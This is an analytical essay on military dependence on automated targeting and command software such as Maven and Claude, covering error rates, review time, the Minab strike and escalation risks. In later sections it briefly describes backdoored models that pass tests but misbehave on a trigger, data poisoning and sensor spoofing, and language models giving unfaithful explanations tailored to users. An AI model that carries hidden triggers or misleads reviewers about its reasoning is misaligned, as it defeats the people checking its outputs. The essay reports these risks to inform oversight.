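# Relying on automated military command decisions that operators cannot check

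## What automated command systems do and what it means to depend on them

Armed forces now use software to find targets, draft plans and warn of attack. A person usually still makes the formal decision, but often acts on the software's output without being able to tell whether it is right. Such dependence can be sensible. Most people rely on weather forecasts they could not check themselves, and forecasters have a long record that anyone can compare with the weather. Whether a commander can reasonably rely on a proposed target or an attack warning in the same way depends on what the software does and what is known about how often it is wrong.

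Command and control is the exercise of authority over forces by gathering information, making decisions, issuing orders and following their execution. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) divides the process into planning, preparing, executing and assessing. The commander drives it by repeating a cycle of understanding the situation, visualising the desired end and a way to reach it, deciding, and directing. According to the doctrine, the purpose of any such cycle is to make decisions "with advantageous speed". This need for speed explains much of the interest in software. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) reported that Pentagon officials were arguing that future conflicts might leave hours, minutes or even seconds for work that then took several days.

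A decision support system is software that gives commanders analyses, predictions or recommendations and leaves the formal decision to a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses much the same definition in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, its commentary on a study it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The system's output is whatever it gives its user, such as a proposed target, a plan or a warning. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) classes software that steers a missile in its last seconds or controls a swarm of drones as physical control, not decision support, because no human uses its output to decide anything.

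People usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, the system, once switched on, selects and engages targets without further intervention. These categories come from weapons policy, in particular the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. A commander can meet the standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The directive also exempts systems that are not weapons, so targeting software that only advises seems to fall outside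 it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) inside an autonomous weapon. The known uses are in decision support, where a person gives approval.

### One target, from sensor to strike

Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is a good example because a fair amount about it is public. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 programme that applied image recognition to drone video. The Pentagon had far more of this video than its analysts could watch. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, now use Maven Smart System, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*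 (2026). The fullest description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents, so parts of it rest on Palantir's own account.

Suppose an enemy missile launcher has parked beside a warehouse. Work toward a strike on it starts before any camera sees it. A commander asks for options, and an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets and "no strike" lists of places such as schools. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* attributes this sequence to Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, and adds that Maven cross-references military databases, such as those of the Defense Intelligence Agency, with open sources to identify potential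 targets. Errors in these records can have serious consequences. According to preliminary findings, an out-of-date record led to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Sensors supply drone video, satellite pictures, radar returns and intercepted signals in formats that often do not fit together, and analysts used to carry findings by hand from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has estimated that 97 percent of the time went on just collecting the data. Maven puts all the data on one map, a process called fusion. At US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fusion drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

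A computer-vision model, software that has learned from examples to recognise kinds of object in images, then finds the launcher in the satellite or drone feed, labels it, and draws a yellow box round it on the user's screen. An analyst reviews the label and confirms or rejects it. Once the launcher counts as a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other units that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. In the older process, a specialist called a "weaponeer" matched targets with munitions by hand.

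A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the strike. Software may play a part in this step too. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes reports that the Pentagon used AI to evaluate whether attacks in Iran were legal. Someone with the authority then approves the target, orders the strike from the same screen, and watches the result through the same sensor feeds. How long approval takes depends on the target. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes an exercise in which an Army corps detected mock enemy equipment in North Carolina and Nevada. The corps could complete its formal review of a sensitive target within two hours, and an artillery brigade and a B-52 bomber then used live munitions.

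Image recognition does the finding and labelling, and had done so for years before anyone added a language model. The language model works on text and on the results of the other components. It answers questions that an officer types in ordinary English, and it can search thousands of the vision models' detections for patterns over time, as a former Maven technology chief told Manson. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that Maven can also sift libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action.

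Accounts differ on whether the language model helps choose targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use Maven with Claude, Anthropic's model, to generate target lists by type and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helps to synchronise the other modules and does not itself recommend targets. These accounts may be closer than they appear. If an officer asks for all radar stations in order of importance, the entries come from vision models and databases, but public information does not establish what produced the order. The source of the ranking matters because an analyst cannot check strategic importance against a picture, as they can a label. Claude supplied Maven's language functions until the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in early 2026 over the company's limits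 on the model's use. The Pentagon has since turned to other suppliers.

### The present scale

US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is roughly one target every minute and a half, and CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven existed. Over 38 days the total reached about 13,000 targets, or some 340 a day. Breaking Defense reported that Maven's users used about 20 billion tokens a day at the peak. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

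These figures count targets that US forces struck with Maven somewhere in the process. They don't show how many proposals the software made or how many of them reviewers rejected, which we would need to know to judge either the software or the reviewers. A comparison from before the war gives a better idea of how the staff work has changed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which had more than 2,000 people and is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history.

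In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a further step, Agent Network. An agent is AI software that carries out tasks for a user, such as running a scheduled search. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and put options before commanders "within seconds". They do not select or strike targets on their own. A person therefore stays in the loop, but the software has more influence over when a question arises and which options reach the commander. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Washington Technology that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, and the outlet added that governing all of them will be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within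 seconds’*, 2026).

### Kinds of output, and what it is to check one

Probasco and colleagues sort the tasks that governments and vendors have proposed for such systems into three groups. Awareness includes mapping friendly and enemy forces and spotting unusual ship movements. Planning and execution includes choosing artillery targets, pairing targets with weapons, and drafting courses of action. Prediction includes forecasting the failure of an engine part, the outcome of a battle, or an enemy's preparations for war. The yellow box round the launcher is an example of awareness, and the ranked list of aircraft is an example of planning. Agent Network also involves prediction, since its first uses include "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

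Products routinely mix the three, and a single output can too. The ICRC contrasts a descriptive output, which classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, with one that gives 85 percent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank posing a threat and recommends long-range artillery. The second output gives the user an identification, a judgement about danger and a plan as one item.

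Direct output monitoring means examining each output to judge whether it is right before anyone acts on it. An analyst does this by looking at the image inside the yellow box and asking whether the object really is a launcher. Testing the system before deployment and monitoring the data going into it may both be valuable, but neither establishes whether the output on the screen is right. Approval doesn't establish this either, because an officer can approve a ranked list without having examined the ranking. According to a commentary in the defence journal War on the Rocks, one risk of automating headquarters work is that officers will trust polished output that they did not build and "cannot easily check". Holland Michel writes in a study for the ICRC that as a system merges more steps, each of which once had a person in it, the user's decision can shrink to whether to rely on the system.

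### When dependence is justified

That judgement needs a standard. A workable one compares the system with the best other way of making the same decision:

*p* × *C* < *L*

Here *p* is the highest error rate compatible with the evidence, *C* is the loss from an error, and *L* is the expected loss per decision under the best alternative method. Dependence is justified if and only if the inequality holds.

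The test's strength depends on the choice of *p*. The true error rate would be ideal, but nobody knows it, and test results and records of use rule out only some of the possible rates. *L* has to include everything that goes wrong with the alternative, including delay. If a human staff needs four hours to confirm the launcher and the launcher drives off after one, that loss counts in favour of the software. A mediocre system can therefore pass the test when the alternative is very bad, and a commander who refuses a system that passes is also making a mistake.

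An example with invented numbers shows how relying on a reliable system can be unjustified. Suppose the system errs once in 1,000 outputs, though nobody knows this, and the staff it would replace err twice in 100, a rate known from long records. An error does the same harm either way, counted as a loss of 1. The expected loss per decision is 0.02 for the staff and 0.001 for the system, so the system is twenty times better. Testers have tried it 50 times, in conditions like those of the war, without an error. A system with error rate *p* gets through *n* independent trials without an error with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If we rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty, the highest remaining rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which for 50 trials is about 0.058. That is nearly three times the staff's loss of 0.02, so relying on the system is unjustified, even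 though it is better, because nobody is in a position to know that it is. About 150 clean trials would bring the figure just below 0.02. With no trials in relevant conditions, the highest possible rate is 1, and the commander could justify relying on the system only if the alternative were worse than certain error.

Human review can reduce the number of wrong outputs that are acted upon. If a fraction *p* of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch a fraction *r* of those, only (1 − *r*) × *p* of all outputs are both wrong and acted upon. But *r* has to be estimated from evidence, and the calculation should use the lowest value the evidence allows.

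The test can be unfair to machines, since it compares the worst plausible case for the software with the average case for the alternative. This is justified where an armed force has measured its existing process, because it then knows more about that process than about the software. Where it has not, it should judge both by their worst plausible case, and the existing process may then have little to recommend it except familiarity.

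There is little evidence validating command software. Probasco and colleagues cite research that found adequate validation for only a few of the tactical and operational models not based on physics, yet commanders receive the others anyway. The Pentagon's policy is to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, and Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, doubt that it has the capacity to evaluate systems before deploying them. The ICRC holds that users can make a lawful decision on the use of force only if they have some means of assessing the system's capabilities and limits in the specific context of use. Holland Michel found "inherent obstacles" to any such assessment, which grow as the systems become more complex and as armed forces apply them to tasks that are harder to define mathematically.

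## Why command outputs are hard to check and errors are so costly

Some obstacles to checking an output come from the software, but others come from war itself and would also hinder a commander who relied on human advisers. Time, separate evidence and feedback are all scarce in command. To check a proposed target, an analyst needs time and some evidence that did not come from the records the software used. Unless someone later finds out whether the target was what it seemed, nobody learns how often such proposals are wrong.

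### Review time

The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post figure of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran. A single team reviewing them in turn would have had 86 seconds for each, and ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes. In the exercise described earlier, an Army corps could complete the formal review of a sensitive target within two hours. If every target took that long, reviewing 1,000 in a day would need about 83 teams working around the clock.

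Nobody has published how long the reviews took. Planners had prepared many of the targets beforehand, which reduced the time pressure on the day. But a review done months earlier helps only if nothing has changed since, and checking for changes also takes time.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish time pressure that comes from the situation from time pressure that commanders create. Their example of the first is nuclear early warning, which uses sensors and analysis to detect a missile attack in time to respond. A missile usually hits its target less than 30 minutes after launch. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster processing will give leaders longer to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that leaders would have to use some of the time gained to verify the output. If the software saves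 *s* minutes of analysis but requires *v* more minutes of verification than existing systems do, leaders gain time only when *s* is greater than *v*. An opaque system could require a good deal of extra verification.

Israel's targeting in Gaza is an example of pressure from above, as the magazines +972 and Local Call described it from anonymous military sources. Automation reportedly raised the production of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source said of the targeting staff that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Another source, who worked with Lavender, a system that marked individual people as suspected militants, reported spending about 20 seconds on each, mostly to make sure that the person was male. Lavender was reportedly wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and 20 seconds is not enough to establish whether someone belongs to an armed group.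 Because the time limit was not set by an incoming attack, commanders could have allowed more time by accepting fewer strikes, though this would have been a military disadvantage.

### Shared records and secrecy

Extra time does little to help a reviewer who reads the same records as the software. The strike on the school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran campaign, shows how such a record can be wrong. It killed at least 175 people, many of them children, according to Iranian state media. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post investigation, describes the database behind American targeting, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps thousands of possible enemy locations. For each location, an agency is responsible for keeping the entry current. The school building had once been part of an Iranian naval base. A wall had separated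 it from the base since 2015, and an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. One person familiar with the strike said the building was an approved target, identified as a factory.

Suppose software proposes such a building as a target because the database lists it as military. A careful reviewer opens the same database, finds a military site and approves. The reviewer would have approved whether the entry was right or wrong, so the approval is not evidence that it was right. The strength of a check can be measured as the probability that the reviewer agrees when the output is right, divided by the probability that the reviewer agrees when it is wrong. For a reviewer who reads only the shared record, this ratio is close to 1, so agreement barely changes the chance of error. Engineers call it common-cause failure when supposedly separate checks fail for the same reason.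 A recent satellite image would have been a better check because it would have shown the wall and the play area. Defense One concludes that Central Command was targeting faster than it could verify its targets against the imagery agency's data.

No one has proven that AI had any part in choosing the school. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the building had not already been on a target list, since the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades. Three people who know the vetting process said that such older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the campaign. If so, the original mistake was human and came before Maven. But software that draws on the database will repeat the mistake faster than staff can correct old entries.

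Parents at the school in Minab could most easily have corrected this entry, because they all knew what the building was, but American planners could not have asked any of them without revealing an interest in it. Secrecy also keeps information from people on the same side. An analyst may be cleared to see a conclusion but not its source, while a colleague in another compartment has a contrary report and does not know that anyone is relying on the conclusion. Allies withhold information from each other too. Many locations on the American and Israeli target lists came from Israeli intelligence, yet two Israeli officials told the Post that nobody had cross-checked or discussed this target with the Israeli military before the strike. It is unclear whether Israel had any information that would have prevented the strike.

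There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. An enemy who knew which sources fed the software would know which ones to falsify. But secrecy about failures is harder to defend, because it lets one unit repeat a mistake another has made. Probasco and colleagues expect military leaders to prefer keeping incident reports inside official channels, but argue that leaders should publish at least some.

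### Forecasts and rare events

In Minab, a camera could have recorded the ground truth, meaning the actual state of affairs against which someone can score an output. But when the output is a forecast of what an enemy intends to do, the commander has to decide before any ground truth is available. Probasco and colleagues point out that we can observe thoughts only indirectly, through what people say and do. Some of the uncertainty would remain even with perfect data, just as someone who has tossed a fair coin a million times still cannot predict the next toss.

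Often the forecast can't be checked even afterwards. Say the software predicts that an enemy brigade gathered near a river will cross at dawn. The commander shells the crossing point overnight, and the brigade stays where it is. Either the shelling prevented an attack or the brigade never meant to cross, and the commander would see the same thing in both cases. The commander can test the forecast cleanly only by leaving the brigade alone. But the forecasts commanders don't act on are mostly ones they find unconvincing, so the forecasts that can be checked are unrepresentative of the ones that lead to action.

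Strikes on buildings are similarly hard to check. Drone video can confirm that a building has collapsed, but usually not that there was a headquarters inside, and the strike may have buried the evidence.

The wording of a forecast can make it easier or harder to examine. Probasco and colleagues compare a display giving a 90 percent chance of an uprising with one showing that unrest followed in 90 percent of the cases with certain indicators. With the second wording, a reviewer can at least ask which cases those were and whether the present one resembles them.

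Developers often score something easier than the real outcome, which is hard to measure. War on the Rocks describes a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system drew up courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their solutions were viable. "Viable" meant roughly that the plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the forces available. A viable plan can still completely misjudge how the enemy will respond, so the 97 percent figure doesn't measure how often the plans would have succeeded. The vendor had also cleaned and organised the data beforehand.

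The gravest decisions are also hard to check because they almost never arise. A weather forecaster learns every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, but an officer who judges whether a nuclear attack has begun may go a whole career without a real one, and the software may never process one either. Even uprisings, which are far more common, number in the hundreds at most, according to Probasco and colleagues, while recorded weather events are vastly more numerous. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), whose title refers to the military cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, gives nuclear war as a case where machine predictions tend to deteriorate because data are sparse.

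By the calculation used earlier, testers would need about 30,000 relevant trials without a mistake to rule out an error rate above one in 10,000. Simulation can provide that many trials, and it can be realistic where physics governs the result, as with a missile's flight. But nobody knows how closely a simulated government matches a real one in its first hour of panic.

A high accuracy figure is also misleading when attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surprise attack begins on one day in 10,000, and that warning software detects every attack but raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. Over 10,000 days it will give one true alarm and about ten false ones. The software is right on 99.9 percent of days, yet when the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about one in eleven. Amoroso and colleagues make the general point that a system's statistical accuracy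 does not allow anyone to predict its behaviour in a particular case, which is what an officer facing an alarm has to judge.

### Opaque models and chains of systems

A reviewer who cannot check a conclusion directly would naturally examine the reasoning behind it. A commander can ask a weaponeer why she chose a munition and judge whether her answer makes sense. A neural network, however, the kind of model behind most current image recognition and all the well-known language models, computes its output from a very large set of numerical parameters learned in training. A reviewer could read every parameter and still not find a reason for the output.

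Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, explain the problem with a curve drawn through a set of points. Where the points are close together, the curve follows the true relationship well. In a wide gap, the curve may be far from the true relationship, but it still has a value there, and nothing about that value shows that it came from the gap. Similarly, a vision model trained on launchers in open desert will produce some label for a launcher under unfamiliar netting in a wood. Techniques for estimating a model's uncertainty can help, but they often need extra computing power and specialist knowledge, and many commercial systems lack them.

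Language models' fluent wording makes their outputs even harder to check. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of a model that was asked how a surgeon "who is the boy's father" was related to the boy. It answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, which is the answer to a well-known riddle that the model had seen many versions of in training. It then explained the riddle's lesson about sexism. Anyone can spot this mistake because the correct answer is in the question. A staff officer reading a summary of 400 intelligence reports has no such advantage if the model has added details to an unusual report to match a more common pattern.

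Asking the model to explain itself may make things worse. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which language models gave justifications that did not reflect how they had reached their answers and that tended to fit what users expected. They also cite evidence that such explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. The gaps and awkward passages in a rough human draft show where the writer was unsure, but a language model's prose is equally smooth where the evidence is strong and where it is missing. According to War on the Rocks, reviewing a finished plan at speed is also a different mental task from building one. An officer who has built a plan has already run into its weak assumptions.

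Errors also accumulate when one system works on another's output. A vision model may label an object a launcher with 85 percent confidence. If the database stores only the word "launcher", the confidence figure is lost. A search tool then counts three such entries in one area, and a language model writes that a battery of three launchers has moved in. If the three labels are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.85³, or about 61 percent, but the sentence reads as fact. That sentence may then end up in a brief. According to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a source who had seen a demonstration of Maven said that officials frequently used the technology in compiling one-page briefs for their superiors. If someone later files such a brief as an intelligence report, the next search will find two documents that report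 the same battery, both based on the same three labels.

Stadelmann and colleagues give a civilian example from industrial inspection of how errors can accumulate. Their model classifies 95 percent of image patches correctly, but a large item may take 30 patches, and the chance of at least one mistake is then 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 percent. This assumes that the mistakes are independent and that a single one spoils the result. Neither assumption necessarily holds for a chain of military systems, where a later component or an alert analyst may catch an earlier error. Finding the error rate of the whole chain therefore requires testing the whole chain, not just each part.

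### Why errors cost more in command

Hospitals and banks also use opaque models, often on incomplete records, but a bank that wrongly blocks a payment soon hears from the customer and can unblock it. A commander can call back an aircraft until it releases its weapon, but cannot correct the error after that. Operators therefore have to check the output before acting, when they have the least evidence. In the test for justified dependence, *p* × *C* < *L*, irreversible harm makes *C* very large, so the evidence has to rule out even small error rates unless the alternative is nearly as dangerous.

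Surgeons and pilots can also make irreversible errors, but they repeat most of their procedures thousands of times under similar conditions, and investigators can study the failures without interference from an enemy. A mistaken belief that a nuclear attack is under way has no comparable history of repetition. Amoroso and colleagues discuss "putative" self-defence, in which a state uses force because it believes in good faith, but wrongly, that it is under attack. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake can excuse the state, but an excuse would not undo the deaths its missiles caused.

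Scale changes the pattern of errors as well as their number. If analysts working separately misjudge one in 100 targets at random, a list of 13,000 targets, roughly the total for the Iran campaign, will have about 130 errors scattered across it. Now suppose that software has a one-in-ten chance of containing a hidden fault that makes it misjudge every building of a certain type, and that such buildings make up a tenth of the list. The average is again 130 errors, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,300. A commander who has seen no errors so far may have sound software, or may not have reached that type of building yet.

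Engineers can correct a software fault everywhere at once, which no one can do with the habits of 1,000 analysts, but only after someone notices it. By 11 March, the day the press reported the preliminary findings about Minab, US forces had struck 5,500 targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Commanders may have known the cause before the public did, but at that pace the same mistake could recur many times during a delay of a few days.

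Military software also faces an enemy who looks for its weaknesses, which most civilian software does not. *Automating the OODA loop* quotes the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote that war directs the will at "an animate object that reacts". Test results are therefore a poor guide to performance in war, because a test measures the average error rate over inputs that the testers chose, and an enemy will choose the inputs on which the software does worst. If a vision model misses 1 percent of vehicles overall but 60 percent of those under a particular kind of netting, an enemy who discovers this will hide as many vehicles as possible under that netting. The commander will then face an error rate much closer to 60 percent than to the 1 percent in the test report.

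Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe several ways to exploit such systems. An enemy can corrupt a model's training data, feed it false sensor readings, or tamper with it so that it behaves normally in tests but misbehaves when a certain trigger appears. Experimenters have observed such failures in frontier models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider it plausible that they would affect command systems too. An enemy can also use decoys, which require no access to the software. Some altered images that defeat a vision model would not fool a human reviewer, but the reviewer has to look at the image and not only at the model's label. Banks also face hostile users, but few fraudsters have a state's resources or as much to gain.

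Outcomes become even less predictable if the enemy also uses automated advice. Suppose side A's software recommends raising readiness by *k* units for every unit side B adds, side B's software recommends *m* units for every unit side A adds, and both commanders follow the advice. If side A falsely detects a one-unit increase, side B will have raised its readiness by *k* × *m* units after one full exchange. The effect fades over further exchanges if that product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. If *k* and *m* are both 1.2, the effect is more than six times the original false reading after five exchanges, although each response on its own looks like a modest precaution.

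Neither side can find this out by testing its own system, because the outcome depends on the product of two factors and each side knows only its own. The forecasts also appear to come true. A's software predicted that B would mobilise, A mobilised in response, and now B is mobilising too. In a slower crisis, officials have time between steps to consider whether the other side is merely frightened, or to telephone and ask. *Automating the OODA loop* draws here on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are especially hard to contain in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled", meaning trouble in one part reaches the others before anyone can intervene.

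The evidence that this would happen is thin. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research in which frontier language models showed a pronounced bias toward escalation in simulated nuclear crises under time pressure. That suggests a high *k*, but simulations are very different from real crises, and commanders can refuse the advice. Designers could also build systems that recommend smaller responses, but they would have to accept the risk that the other side had not done the same.

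### How dependence becomes hard to undo

A commander who comes to doubt a system should be able to stop using it. Stopping is easy in the first month and gets harder as the headquarters adapts to the software.

Staff numbers are one reason. An armed force that can match the work of 2,000 people with 20 has a motive to reassign the rest, and results like those at Nellis strengthen that motive. War on the Rocks favours smaller headquarters, partly because drones and long-range weapons make large ones easy to find and hit. It proposes cutting mainly the staff who produce information and keeping the experienced officers who can challenge it. This is sensible for the current generation, but it is less clear where the next experienced officers would come from, since people have usually learned to challenge estimates by spending years producing them. A small staff is also less able to cope if it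 loses a section chief or its network connection during a battle.

Operators can lose skill even when their posts are kept. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that repeated deference to AI recommendations may erode operators' ability to make complex assessments unaided. They don't measure this in military staffs, and the size of the effect is uncertain. If it does occur, *L*, the loss to expect without the software, rises as the staff gets worse, so software that used to fail the test *p* × *C* < *L* can pass without having improved. An armed force that wants to avoid this has to compare the software with the staff it could have kept in practice, including what that practice would have cost, and not only with the staff it has left.

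The software itself can also become deeply embedded, and the Pentagon's attempt to stop using Claude in 2026 is an unusually public example. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The United States attacked Iran the next day. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude during the strikes, only hours after the order, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battle scenarios.

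This did not breach the order. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that Trump also announced a six-month phase-out, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months. The phase-out shows that the government judged it could not, or should not, switch the model off on the eve of a war, even though it had just declared the supplier a risk to national security.

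In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By then, Maven contained many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others deliberately delayed the change because they were still using Claude to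 create workflows.

In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the migration of classified work was still under way, although the six-month deadline had passed in late August. On 5 October, a little over seven months after the order, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in military operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said the delay showed that such models "are not just plug and play".

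Some of this delay came from a legal dispute rather than technical difficulty. Anthropic was challenging the government in court, and an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk only on 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The chief information officer of one federal agency told Reuters that it would go slowly because it expected a settlement. Users' reluctance to give up Claude shows that they found it useful, but not that it was accurate, because people can find a tool useful for years without knowing how often it is wrong. Stopping was also possible, since some staff returned to Excel, though they worked more slowly. If Defense One is right that Claude was an add-on to Maven, the targeting system could have continued without it.

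Still, the dispute was about the terms of use, and the Pentagon could take seven months to replace Claude. If it had discovered that the model was systematically misreading a certain kind of report, it would have had to do the same rebuilding in much less time. Operators who had worked with Claude for a year may also have learned where it tended to go wrong, and little of that knowledge carries over to a different company's model. One contractor told Reuters that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Users can at least notice that fault by asking twice. They cannot find a consistent error that way, and with a new model they have to start collecting evidence about such errors from the beginning.

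## The case for relying on fast systems with a person approving

Some people accept these problems and support using the software anyway, as long as a person approves the important decisions. They argue that delay is dangerous in war, that people make mistakes too, and that software can process far more data than any staff. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, made this case in a video statement during the Iran campaign in March 2026. He said that AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, expects people to become less involved in individual strikes. He has argued that jamming will cut the links between operators and their machines, so people will have to set objectives and limits in advance.

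### What the official documents require

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the argument policy in the AI Acceleration Strategy, a memorandum he signed on 9 January 2026. He told the department's leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. The memorandum does not estimate either risk.

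The best-known requirement is that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer agree a delivery schedule with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The Pentagon must therefore be able to deploy a model within 30 days, though the wording leaves open whether it must deploy every one. But the ability to meet the schedule is a primary criterion for choosing suppliers, so a vendor that wanted three months for military testing would be at a disadvantage. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements. Contracts for AI services must also allow "any lawful use". Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* links this rule to the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

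Besides competing with a rival, Hegseth wants operators to try new tools, report back within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". On this view, speed also makes the software safer, because a fault that would survive for years in a traditional programme is fixed in a week. This is plausible for faults that users notice, such as a search tool that crashes or a map that shows a friendly unit in the sea. Fast updates help much less when the software picks a wrong target and nobody notices. The strategy requires officials to measure deployment speed, cycle time, usage, mission impact and the "objectivity" of models, but it doesn't explicitly require an error rate.

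President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 5 June 2026) puts more weight on reliability. It orders agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay", but also to ensure that all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. That standard is sensible for a logistics program but weak for a strike, because the outcome appears only after the weapon has landed.

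The memorandum also keeps commanders "responsible and accountable", though the obligations it names in that passage concern free speech, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. Its public text does not require a person to approve each strike. The assurance that someone will comes mostly from officials. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", in a story republished as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The same story reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. A new chapter on the future describes systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones. This is compatible with the official's statement, which described present practice, but the doctrine treats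 a person's approval as something the armed forces may later give up.

### How much a delay costs

The argument from speed depends on how long a review takes compared with how long the target stays. Suppose a missile launcher stays in place for an hour on average and is equally likely to drive off at any moment. The chance that it is still there after *t* hours is *e*^(−*t*), which is 85 percent after ten minutes and 14 percent after two hours. Most such launchers would therefore leave before a two-hour review ended.

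Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of the proposed launchers are really something else, that a review catches 80 percent of these mistakes, and that a wrong strike does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good. If a correct strike is worth 1, the review prevents 0.05 × 0.8 × 10, or 0.4, of harm per proposal. It also loses 0.95 × (1 − *e*^(−*t*)) because real launchers escape during the *t* hours it takes. The gain and the loss are equal at about 33 minutes. A commander should therefore insist on a 20-minute review but skip a two-hour one, even though both catch the same mistakes.

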